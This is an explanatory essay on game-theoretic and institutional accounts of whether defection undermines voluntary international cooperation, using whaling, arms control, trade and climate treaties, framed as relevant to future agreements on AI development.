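# Does defection undermine voluntary international cooperation? The evidence, and what it implies for AI development

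## What cooperation without a central authority means and how it can be tested

States make agreements on tariffs, fish catches, weapons and pollution, but no world government exists to punish a state that cheats, stays out or leaves. Some of these agreements fail and some last. For example, the Soviet Union secretly broke the international whaling rules for decades, yet a later ban on commercial whaling has lasted since the 1980s. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether voluntary cooperation can survive defection, which means a party's failure to do its part. The answer matters for any future agreement to limit AI development, which would also lack an enforcer.

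### Anarchy, and what two schools expect of it

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority above states that can enforce rules on them, not disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that anarchy has given rise to both arms races and arms control, and to both trade wars and tariff truces. Sovereign states cannot hand ultimate control over their conduct to anyone else, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, and the fear of a broken promise can block a deal that would leave everyone better off. But anarchy is constant and the results vary, so anarchy alone cannot explain why some agreements hold and others do not.

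Cooperation also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) used the word only for cases where governments adjust their policies to what others want. When each government's self-interested policy already suits the others, he called the situation harmony, and no cooperation is needed. Harmony is less common than it seems, even among friendly countries. They all gain overall from open trade, but some industries lose when foreign competitors improve. Governments protect the industries that have influence at home, usually at the expense of producers abroad, and so end up negotiating over trade even though it benefits all their countries.

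Realists expect little from such negotiations. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the school its modern form, argued that states under anarchy can rely only on themselves and must put their security first. A government therefore has to worry that its partner will cheat, and also that its partner will gain more even if both comply and use that advantage to become more powerful. On this view, agreements last as long as they suit the strongest members. A serious defection should lead others to defect, because a state that keeps restraining itself while a rival does not will fall behind. Some theorists think a dominant power, or hegemon, can create and maintain rules for everyone, as the United States did for the world economy after 1945. They expect those rules to weaken as the hegemon declines.

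Keohane also assumed self-interested states and no enforcer, but he was more hopeful about cooperation. He argued that egoists can cooperate if they monitor one another and expect to keep dealing with one another, and if enough of them will cooperate as long as others do. International regimes help them do this. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade. Regimes have no police, but they make it more damaging for a government to go back on its word, and they make information easier to get and further agreements easier to reach. Keohane conceded that regimes are often fragile and that governments bend and break their rules. But he also thought regimes were easier to maintain than to create, so one could outlive the hegemon that founded it. Institutionalists, as this school's followers are known, can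 therefore expect cooperation to survive a fair amount of defection.

Keohane took his explanation of the purpose of regimes from economics. In one of his examples, soot from a paint factory settles on the washing in a laundry's yard. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the soot would stop even if the law let the factory pollute, because the laundry could pay the factory some sum between those two figures and both would be better off. That result depends on clear legal liability, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, so states miss bargains that would benefit all of them, and they build regimes to supply rough versions of these conditions.

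### Three games

Game theory makes these expectations easier to check. A game lists the choices open to each party and how each party ranks the possible results. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is state A's ranking of that result and the second is state B's, with higher numbers being better. The numbers show only the order of preference, which Oye notes is all that matters when the parties meet once.

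The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects in a major crime. If both keep silent, each draws a light sentence on a minor charge. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the partner draws a very heavy sentence; if both inform, both draw a moderate one. Two states whose fleets hunt the same whales can face the same choice over a catch limit:

| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
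|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A exceeds it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the agreed limit, A gets 4 by exceeding it and 3 by keeping to it. If B exceeds the limit, A gets 2 by exceeding it too and 1 by keeping to it. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Defection here means taking more than the agreed share, whether from greed or from fear of being the only one to hold back. A defector gets the most while the other side still cooperates, so it has good reason to hide its defection.

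A promise to cooperate does not help if two states meet only once, because each still gains by breaking it. Such a promise is not self-enforcing, a term for agreements that each party prefers to keep, given how the others would respond if it broke them. It can become self-enforcing when the same states meet repeatedly and answer defection with defection, under conditions set out in the theory of repeated games.

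In the stag hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. If all hold their places, all eat well. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit eats lightly and lets the stag escape, and the others go hungry. If everyone chases rabbits, each has some chance of a light meal. The equivalent for states might be a new weapon that neither wants to build unless the other is building it:

| | B holds back | B builds |
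|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching whatever B does. Neither state can do better than joint restraint, so a state defects only as a precaution, when it doubts that the other will hold back. An agreement to hold back is therefore self-enforcing as long as each state believes the other will keep it. If they lose that belief, both build, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Because cooperation depends on this belief, writers have used the story to support opposite arguments. Waltz used it to show how common interests fail to produce cooperation under anarchy, whereas Rousseau, who first told it, meant to show that people could cooperate with no lasting obligation to one another, and Oye sided with him.

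In a game of pure coordination, the parties have no conflict of interest at all; they only need to make matching choices. Two ships that meet head-on will pass safely if both turn to starboard or both turn to port, and may collide if they choose differently:

| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns to starboard** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A turns to port** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

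A captain who defects, by departing from the rule that the other ship follows, endangers both ships and has nothing to gain by doing it secretly. Keohane likened regimes in part to such conventions, which people follow because others do, even though a different rule might have worked as well. States hardly need inspectors for such a rule, but they do need to publish it and make sure that everyone understands it.

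It is often hard to tell which game states are playing. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. Oye took this warning seriously and advised analysts to consider the more common explanations first. When they see conflict, they should first suspect deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If Washington and Moscow both prefer an arms race to arms control, the lack of a treaty is not a failure of cooperation, because they have no common interest in one. When analysts see cooperation, they should first suspect harmony, in which nobody has a reason to defect. We can't learn how cooperation copes with defection from agreements made under those conditions.

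The payoffs can also change while an agreement is in force. Oye cites work on tariffs which found that during business downturns, governments see less value in mutual openness and more in protection at others' expense. He also cites work on weapons that favour the attacker, which increase the reward for striking or arming first. States may therefore sign an agreement in good faith when their situation resembles a stag hunt, and find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma ten years later.

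### Five ways to defect

Each state has only two choices in the tables, but with real treaties, a state that does not want to restrain itself has at least five ways to avoid doing so.

| Kind of defection | What the state does | Does it break the agreement? | Can the others see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Never joins, and carries on as before | No | Yes |
| Using a legal exemption | Joins, then relies on an objection, a reservation or an exception | No | Usually |
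| Open breach | Breaks a rule without hiding it | Yes | Yes |
| Concealed breach | Breaks a rule and reports that it has kept it | Yes | Only if someone finds out |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement | Not if it follows the exit clause | Yes |

The third column matters a great deal to lawyers, but whaling has the same effect on whales whether the state responsible broke the rule, objected to it or never signed. In each case that state may be a free rider, a party that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A country that stays out but has no whaling fleet and wants none is not a free rider, because it takes nothing from the others.

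Whether defection is open or hidden matters to the other members. When a state objects to a rule or announces its withdrawal, they know not to count on its compliance and can decide whether to retaliate, bargain or carry on without it. When a state breaks a rule secretly, they continue to restrain themselves in return for less than they think they are getting. Once they discover the breach, they have reason to doubt every other report they have received, including the honest ones.

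This also makes defection hard to count. A tally of broken rules omits states that stayed out, used an exemption or left lawfully, and it includes concealed breaches only after someone exposes them. Before the false Soviet catch reports came to light, such a tally would have classed the Soviet fleets as compliant. A low number of recorded violations may therefore reflect either good compliance or weak monitoring.

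### Participation, compliance and depth

An agreement can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so assessing it requires three measures. Participation is how many of the states that matter have joined. Compliance is whether members do what the agreement says. Depth, the measure people most often forget, is how much the agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise have done.

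Take ten states that each emit 100 tonnes of some pollutant a year. New technology is about to bring each of them down to 80 tonnes, treaty or no treaty, for a total of 800. Here are three treaties that they might sign:

| Limit per member | States that join | Members that comply | Total emissions | Cut due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 tonnes | 10 | 10 | 800 | 0 |
| 50 tonnes | 10 | 8 | 560 | 240 |
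| 50 tonnes | 6 | 6 | 620 | 180 |

(States that stay out or break the limit emit 80 tonnes, and states that comply with the lower limit emit exactly 50.)

Every state joins and complies with the treaty that has the 85-tonne limit, but it achieves nothing. The most effective treaty is the one that two of its ten members break. When only six states join, all six comply, but the result depends on what the other four do. If those four take over business that the members have given up, and each emits 45 tonnes more than it otherwise would, the whole saving disappears.

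Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, applied this point to an optimistic literature about international regulation. Other scholars had reported that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little attention to enforcement. These scholars concluded that the remaining lapses called for better management and that future cooperation could grow the same way. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally high but rejected this lesson, because governments often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. States don't need the threat of punishment to comply with such treaties, but they might need it to comply with treaties that demand more.

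The objection is strong, and it makes testing harder. Participation is recorded, and inspectors can at least try to measure compliance, but measuring depth requires estimating what states would have done without the agreement, which no one can observe. Researchers have to infer this from earlier trends, from comparable states outside the agreement, or from what governments gave up to stay in. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs, but they study people rather than governments.

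Explanations of why regimes exist face a similar difficulty. Keohane warned that an institution may seem to have arisen because of the service it performs when it arose by accident or for another purpose. In a competitive market, firms that do badly tend to disappear, which is some reason to think the survivors perform well. States rarely disappear, so a treaty may last for decades with little effect. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that it works, unless members had to give something up to keep it.

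### What to ask of each case

Trade disputes, fishing quotas and missile treaties have little in common on the surface. The same four questions make them comparable:

1. What counted as defection? The answer should include lawful ways of avoiding restraint as well as breaches, and should say whether the defector had a real temptation to resist.
2. How did the others find out? They may have had inspectors, trade statistics or satellites, or the defector may simply have told them.
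3. What did the others do? They might retaliate, offer better terms, shut the defector out of some benefit, or put up with it.
4. Did cooperation hold, shrink, become shallower or collapse?

After a defection, cooperation holds if the remaining members continue to restrain themselves about as much as before. It shrinks if members leave or stop complying. It becomes shallower if members loosen the agreement's limits to keep it alive, and recorded compliance can then remain excellent. It collapses if restraint ends, even if the treaty formally remains in force. A change that follows a defection was not necessarily caused by it. For example, a fishing agreement can break down after someone cheats because the cheating destroyed trust, or because the fish were running out and every government was already looking for a way to leave.

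## When reciprocity deters defection: repeated games

Two whaling fleets that share a stock set their catches every season, and each eventually learns what the other took. Each can therefore promise to keep to the catch limit as long as the other does. This is reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. It works if the loss of future cooperation outweighs what a fleet could gain by cheating now, and game theory gives the exact threshold.

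### Permanent retaliation

Under the simplest and harshest threat, each state cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. They label the four possible payoffs with letters. If one state defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each state gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. When states meet repeatedly, the sizes of these payoffs matter as well as their order, because each state has to weigh a gain now against losses later. Suppose that in each year T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0.

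The calculation also requires a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period ahead is worth today. It reflects both impatience and doubt about whether there will be a next period. If a government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and sees a 10% chance that the arrangement will no longer serve a purpose by then, its δ is about 0.86.

A state that cooperates for ever receives R in every period, which is worth

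R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that defects receives T once and P in every period after that, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well as defection when the first sum is no smaller than the second, and that simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state that defects gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If δ is exactly 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 today, so the state gains nothing by defecting.

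The threat is also credible. Once the other side has switched to permanent defection, a state gets 1 a year by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so carrying out the threat is in its interest. No threat in this game is harsher, because a state can always secure at least 1 a year by defecting. So if δ is below 0.5, no strategy can sustain full cooperation.

Above 0.5, the theory proves that cooperation is possible, but not that it will occur. If each state expects the other to defect whatever happens, each does best to defect as well, however patient it is, so permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. There are many others, including some in which the states cooperate only in certain years. Which equilibrium the states reach depends not only on the payoffs but also on what they expect of each other, and so on their history and what they manage to negotiate. Oye repeats the strategist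 Thomas Schelling's warning that an equilibrium may have little influence on real events unless people can reach it by less sophisticated means than mathematics.

### Why slow detection does so much damage

In the calculation above, the victim responds after one period. Suppose instead that it takes k periods to discover the defection and respond. The defector then receives T for k periods before it drops to P, and the condition becomes

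δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, defection is deterred only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. The table gives the lowest δ that deters defection for several delays. The last column shows the total payoff from defecting for a state with a δ of 0.9, which would get 30 by cooperating forever.

| Periods before the victim responds (k) | Lowest δ that deters defection | Total from defecting if δ is 0.9 |
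|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 23.8 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 36.1 |

This state would lose by cheating if its partner caught it within four years, but it would gain if the partner took seven. Delay weakens deterrence because the defector collects the high payoff for longer and the punishment moves further into the future, where it counts for less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim can't offset the delay with a more severe penalty, since permanent defection is already the harshest punishment available.

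Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a condition of the same form for states that act continuously rather than year by year. His condition depends on the detection lag multiplied by the rate at which states discount the future. Halving the lag therefore helps as much as halving the discount rate, and it is usually easier to arrange inspections than to make governments more patient. If states could detect and answer a defection instantly, none would gain from defecting, so there would be no enforcement problem.

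Fearon found some support for this in the early Cold War. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections in the 1950s, and American administrations argued that arms control without them was unenforceable and dangerous. The first serious bargaining produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Each side could easily tell if the other resumed atmospheric testing, and could then resume its own. Satellites later made it possible to bargain over missiles.

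### Payoffs, future dealings and numbers

Oye's essay introduced a collection of case studies ranging from arms races to bank debt, and Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane reviewed the cases in the concluding essay. Both essays attribute the results to three conditions: the payoffs, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players. The payoffs are already in the formula. Cooperation is easier to sustain when mutual cooperation is much better than mutual defection, and when cheating a cooperative partner brings little extra.

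Governments can change these payoffs to some extent. Oye mentions buying weapons that suit defence better than attack, and stationing troops on an ally's exposed frontier, where they would be in danger if the government broke its promise to help. A government can also publicise an agreement, which gives it more to lose by breaking it. But such measures can leave a country vulnerable. If it lets its inefficient industries close, it has less to gain from returning to protection, but it also suffers more if its partners do.

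States can nearly always expect to deal with one another again, and Oye thought only a nuclear war was likely to end that expectation. He considered another requirement much harder to meet, that one round must not change the payoffs of the next. States set military budgets every year on much the same terms, but a surprise attack can change every round that follows, so a state that fears one is close to playing a single round. Leaders also differ in how much they discount the future. One in a final term has less reason to care about it than one who hopes for re-election.

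A known end date also undermines cooperation. In the last round, states have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye gave this argument little weight because governments rarely know which round will be the last. They can also create more rounds. In Oye's example, if the parties to a deal exchanging thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil divide it into a series of payments and deliveries, neither can gain much by cheating on any one of them. Governments can also link an issue that arises only once, such as a devaluation, to one that recurs, such as trade.

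Reciprocity is harder to sustain among many states. There is more to negotiate and more conduct to watch, and a greater chance that at least one state is impatient or cannot control its own officials. It also becomes difficult to punish only the state that defected. Oye gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with 20 prisoners instead of two, in which a confession by any one of them could convict them all. A prisoner who retaliates by confessing punishes everyone, including those who kept silent.

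The problem is worst for a public good, a benefit such as cleaner air that reaches everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose each of 20 states can give up 10 each year to restrain its pollution, which gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all 20 do so, each gets 20 − 10 = 10. If one stops, it gets 19 and the others get 9 each. The other 19 could threaten to stop as well, which would leave everyone with nothing. If believed, that threat would deter any state whose δ is at least 0.47. But each loyal state would lose 9 a year by carrying it out, so the loyal states would do better to continue without the defector, and a defector that foresees this has little to fear.

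Oye's remedy is to create regimes, which can define violations clearly and organise punishment that falls only on the violator. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that no member should sell to the Soviet Union. Selling anything else did not count as defection and so did not warrant retaliation. According to Oye, Axelrod and Keohane also concluded that regimes can reinforce reciprocity. Another remedy is to cooperate in smaller groups and accept smaller gains. That can work for trade, because a country can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to others. It fails for an embargo, which a single outside supplier may be enough to defeat.

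### Mistakes and forgiveness

To punish a defection, states must first recognise it, and often they can't. The United States and the European Community disagreed, for example, over whether certain domestic policies amounted to export subsidies. A state may also defect without its leaders intending it, because an industry or ministry blocks what they promised.

Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation. Suppose two states each have a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake in a given year is nearly 10%, so their cooperation will last about ten years on average, even if neither ever cheats.

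Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy. A state that follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other state's previous move. Axelrod showed that it does better than the alternatives when states can recognise defection reliably and respond in kind, but a mistake can lead two states that follow it to take turns defecting. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection, B defects in the next round while A cooperates. In the round after that, A copies B's defection while B copies A's cooperation, and the pattern repeats. Each then gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A further mistake may restore cooperation or leave both defecting and getting 1 each.

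States can guard against this by waiting for more evidence or by limiting the punishment, but both make cheating more attractive. If a state waits one more period before it responds, k rises from 1 to 2 and the lowest δ that deters defection rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If it responds promptly but returns to cooperation after two periods of mutual defection, δ must be at least 0.62, or 0.54 with three periods. Fairly patient states can therefore use short punishments, so that a mistake leads to a few periods of lost cooperation rather than the end of the agreement.

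States are also tempted to forgive deliberate defections. After one, both states face years of getting 1 when they could be getting 3, so both would gain by agreeing to start afresh, which game theorists call renegotiation. If states expect to renegotiate, the threat of punishment no longer deters them, because a defector can take its gain and then propose a new start.

One answer is to let the victim benefit from the punishment. Suppose that after a defection the offender must cooperate for one period while the victim defects, and that both then return to normal. The victim gets 5 in that period, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The offender gets 0 but accepts this because it restores cooperation. With these payoffs the scheme deters defection if δ is at least 0.67, which is more patience than permanent retaliation requires. Both sides must also agree about who defected, so mistakes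 are again a problem.

### How a long future can delay agreement

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and they usually disagree about the terms. Terms that favour one side are harder to enforce. Suppose cooperation still yields 6 a year in total, but one state gets 4 and the other 2. The favoured state will comply if its δ is at least 0.25, but the other needs a δ of at least 0.75. Very patient states can sustain even such lopsided deals, so they have more possible deals to argue over.

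Fearon showed that patience can delay cooperation. In his model, two states must settle on one of two deals, both of which they prefer to no deal. Each holds out for the deal it likes better until one gives in, and meanwhile they go without the benefits of cooperation. The more they value the future, the more the better deal is worth to them and the less they mind waiting for it. In one example, the better deal brings a state 20% more than the worse one, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the least efficient equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, a discount rate of 2% would raise the average wait to five years.

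Fearon thought this explained the arms race of the 1950s better than fear of cheating did. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. He wanted to hold out for better terms, even though the race was costly. Trade negotiators have behaved similarly. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, they made the key concessions only in 1967, when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Fearon offered these cases as a preliminary assessment and acknowledged that talks also drag on for other reasons, such as complexity.

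Case studies of negotiations tend to find more haggling over terms than worry about cheating. But governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to break down, so the cases in which cheating is the greatest obstacle may never reach negotiations. Little worry about cheating among negotiators is therefore weak evidence that enforcement is easy. Fearon saw the parallel with the argument by Downs and colleagues that a good compliance record is also weak evidence, because the treaties may be shallow.

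Fearon's result on delay also has limits. In the standard models, states that can split the difference and know how much each would lose without a deal usually agree at once. When states are unsure of each other's position, the theory gives no clear answer. In talks among many states, a government that holds out also risks exclusion. During the negotiations that led to the Single European Act, for instance, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free-trade area when talks with Britain stalled. The objection also concerns only how long states take to reach an agreement. In Fearon's model, as in the simple formula, patient states can more easily keep an agreement once they have one.

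Patience can do more harm when one side expects to grow stronger. The political scientist Tingley studied bargaining in which the rising side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The more the other side values the future, and the more likely it thinks that future is to arrive, the more reason it has to fight now. In that setting, a greater chance of continued dealings makes war more likely.

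### Relative gains and the risk of conquest

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) based the main case against the institutionalists on the realist worry that a partner will gain more. To include this concern in the formula, suppose that a state adds to its own payoff half of any lead it has over the other and subtracts half of any deficit. Defecting against a cooperative partner is then worth 7.5 to it rather than 5, while mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1. The lowest δ that deters defection rises from 0.5 to 0.69, or to 0.78 if the state counts the whole lead. A concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder, but it rules out an equal deal only for a state that cares about nothing except the gap.

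Unequal deals raise a different problem. Fearon argued that a gap in gains should block a deal only if the state that falls behind fears that its partner will later use the advantage to coerce it. Reciprocity may not help in that case, because the growing gap weakens the threat of retaliation. Robert Powell and others formally analysed such commitment problems. But Duncan Snidal pointed out that Grieco's side had not explained why states could not divide the gains to preserve the balance between them. Grieco replied that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible that bargaining would routinely remove the problem.

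The evidence Fearon reviewed did not favour Grieco's argument on trade. The United States, the European Community and Japan bargained hard for advantage, but showed little sign of fearing military threats or economic extortion by their partners. They may simply have wanted a larger share. The argument is stronger for weapons, where an advantage can directly give a state the power to coerce others.

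In the extreme case, a single defection leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states choosing how much to arm and whether to attack. A state that disarms too far may invite an attack that leaves it unable to punish anyone, so even patient states may have to keep paying for some weapons. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended Fearon's model and argued that under certain conditions a larger offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes, although most scholars would expect it to increase the danger. If he is right, a technology that favours the attacker does not always make restraint harder to sustain.

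## Why countries stay out of treaties and what makes them join

A state can stay out of a treaty without breaking a promise, because under international law an agreement binds only the sovereign states that consent to it. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) traces this principle to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. Because consent is required, each government can free ride on the restraint of others. Economists who study pollution treaties have calculated how many governments would join despite this incentive, and the number is usually small.

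### The membership game

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) model treaty membership as a game. Each government first decides whether to join. The members then do what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

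Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, used a simple model of 100 identical countries, each of which can provide one unit of restraint. A country that provides its unit lowers its own payoff by c and raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. If c is between 1 and 100, no country will provide its unit alone, because it would lose c and gain only 1. But if all 100 provide theirs, each has a net gain of 100 − c.

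If k countries sign and all restrain themselves, each member gets k − c. If they do nothing, each gets 0. They will act only if k is at least c, so the smallest treaty that leads to restraint has c members, rounded up to a whole number. With c = 3.5, that is four members, who get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. If one leaves, the other three would get −0.5 each by continuing to restrain themselves, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth country gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. The treaty is stable because no country gains by joining or leaving.

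Countries gain by leaving any larger treaty until only four members are left. In a treaty of 60, for example, each member gets 56.5, but a country that leaves gets 59, because the other 59 still do much better by continuing than by stopping. The leaver saves the cost of 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 that it was providing to itself, for a net gain of 2.5. Each of the last four would rather be among the 96 outsiders, and stays only because the treaty would fail without it.

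### Small treaties where they would do most good

Barrett's most discouraging result concerns which treaties attract members. The table compares three levels of cost, still with 100 countries.

| Cost of a unit (c) | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all 100 restrain themselves | Total gain reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 9,650 | 386 | 4% |
| 59.5 | 60 | 4,050 | 2,430 | 60% |
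| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Only four of the 100 countries join when restraint requires little sacrifice and cooperation could achieve most, while all 100 join when there is almost nothing to gain. A member stays only if the others would stop restraining themselves once it left, and they would stop only if the treaty was barely worth having. In all three rows, the members get just 0.5 each. Barrett found much the same in both of his 1994 models, one of which was a repeated game whose members could renegotiate. When many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than having no treaty.

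In this example, the choice is all or nothing, but real governments can decide how much to cut. Adding that choice to the model lowers participation further. In a version with ten identical countries, each unit cut still gives every country a benefit of 1, but each further unit costs more than the last, so cutting *a* units costs *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Treaty members also count each other's benefits, so each country in a treaty of *m* members cuts *m* units.

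| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

When a country leaves a treaty of four, the other three still cut pollution, by 3 units instead of 4, so the country that left comes out ahead. Nordhaus derived the same limit of two or three members in a simple climate model, and *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) also gives three as the maximum in the standard version. The same problem arises with vaccination. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) modelled 15 identical countries whose travellers spread infections across borders, and found that only three would keep to a joint vaccination programme.

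Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox, although he describes the coalitions as either small or shallow. Nearly universal membership of a treaty is therefore evidence against the theory only if the treaty also requires a lot of its members. Downs and colleagues made the same point about compliance.

The result depends on how the other countries respond when one leaves. If the remaining nine members of the ten-country treaty stopped cooperating altogether, the leaver would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so no country would leave. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the thesis that stable coalitions are small with a more optimistic one, that a treaty among all the countries can be stable. Such a treaty depends on the same threat as in the earlier example of 20 polluting states. Carrying it out would also hurt the remaining members,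 since each of the nine would drop from 41.5 to 9.5.

### Withholding a benefit from outsiders

Outsiders do well in these examples because nobody can stop them from enjoying cleaner air. A treaty can attract more members if it also offers something only members get, such as access to one another's markets. In the 100-country example, a country that leaves a large treaty gains c − 1, or 2.5 when c is 3.5. It has no reason to leave if it would lose at least that much from being excluded.

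Being shut out of markets hurts a country more when more countries have joined the treaty. Suppose an outsider loses 0.05 for every member but saves 2.5 by staying out. If 20 other countries have joined, it loses only 1.0, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, it loses 4.0, so it joins. The tipping point is 50 other members, where the loss equals the saving. Once membership passes that point, the treaty grows until all 100 countries have joined. Otherwise it shrinks back to four.

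A treaty well past its tipping point can also survive many defections. If all 100 countries are members and 49 leave, each of the remaining 51 still has 50 partners and so has no reason to leave. But one more departure would lead the others to start leaving too, and in practice nobody would know exactly where the tipping point is.

Exclusion can't support every treaty. Even when the other 99 countries are members, a country in this example loses only 4.95 by staying out, which is too little to make it join if c is above 5.95. Exclusion may also hurt the countries that impose it. In Barrett's model, when members and outsiders can't trade with each other, both sides lose the gains from that trade, so the members of a small treaty lose their trade with most of the world. If every country loses 0.05 for each country on the other side of the ban, the tipping point rises from 50 other members to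 75.

Members have to be willing to bear the cost of penalizing countries that stay out. Klepac and colleagues considered travel restrictions as a penalty for staying out of a vaccination agreement, and assumed that members would impose them only if they themselves gained more than they lost.

### Minimum-participation clauses

Many treaties enter into force only once a set number of states ratify them. In principle, this requirement can make every signature decisive. If the 100-country treaty required all 100 members, each country would choose between 96.5 with the treaty and 0 without it, so all would sign.

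Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, doubted that governments would stick to such a rule. If one country refused to join, the other 99 could drop the clause and still get 95.5 each, leaving the holdout with 99. A government that expects this has good reason to refuse. As evidence, Gersbach and colleagues noted that nearly all the other members of the Paris Agreement declared that they would stay after the United States announced its withdrawal. This is only modest support for their argument, because governments set their own targets under the agreement and many could stay in at little cost.

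A minimum number of members is more useful when the treaty also shuts outsiders out of members' markets. If countries do better inside the treaty only once 50 others have joined, early joiners would have to restrain themselves while most countries still did better outside. No country has to take that risk if the treaty takes effect only with 51 members. After that, members stay because they would lose market access by leaving, so the treaty doesn't rely on a threat, which wouldn't be credible, to abandon it entirely if one member leaves.

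### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus applied the idea of exclusion to climate change, with estimates for actual economies. Members of his proposed club would maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Many earlier proposals would instead have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thought this would do little to attract members, because much of a country's pollution comes from producing things it doesn't export. The United States exported less than 1% of the electricity it generated, so a border charge would hardly have affected its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff is cruder, but it is meant to make staying out expensive.

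In one of his examples, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are annual net benefits to the United States in billions of 2011 dollars.

| American decision | No tariff | 4% tariff on non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Join | −1.2 | 35.5 |
| Gain from joining | −8.2 | 44.1 |

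Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $11.6 billion more in emission cuts and spare it only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. The tariff makes joining worthwhile, but mostly because the United States would gain an estimated $36.7 billion by imposing tariffs on the countries still outside. That gain disappears as those countries join. Nordhaus also estimated that if every other country were a member, a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it stayed out.

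He ran the model for 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 3% or more were enough to obtain all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff obtained nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. A club that demands too much can also achieve less than a more modest one. With medium tariffs, the average world carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

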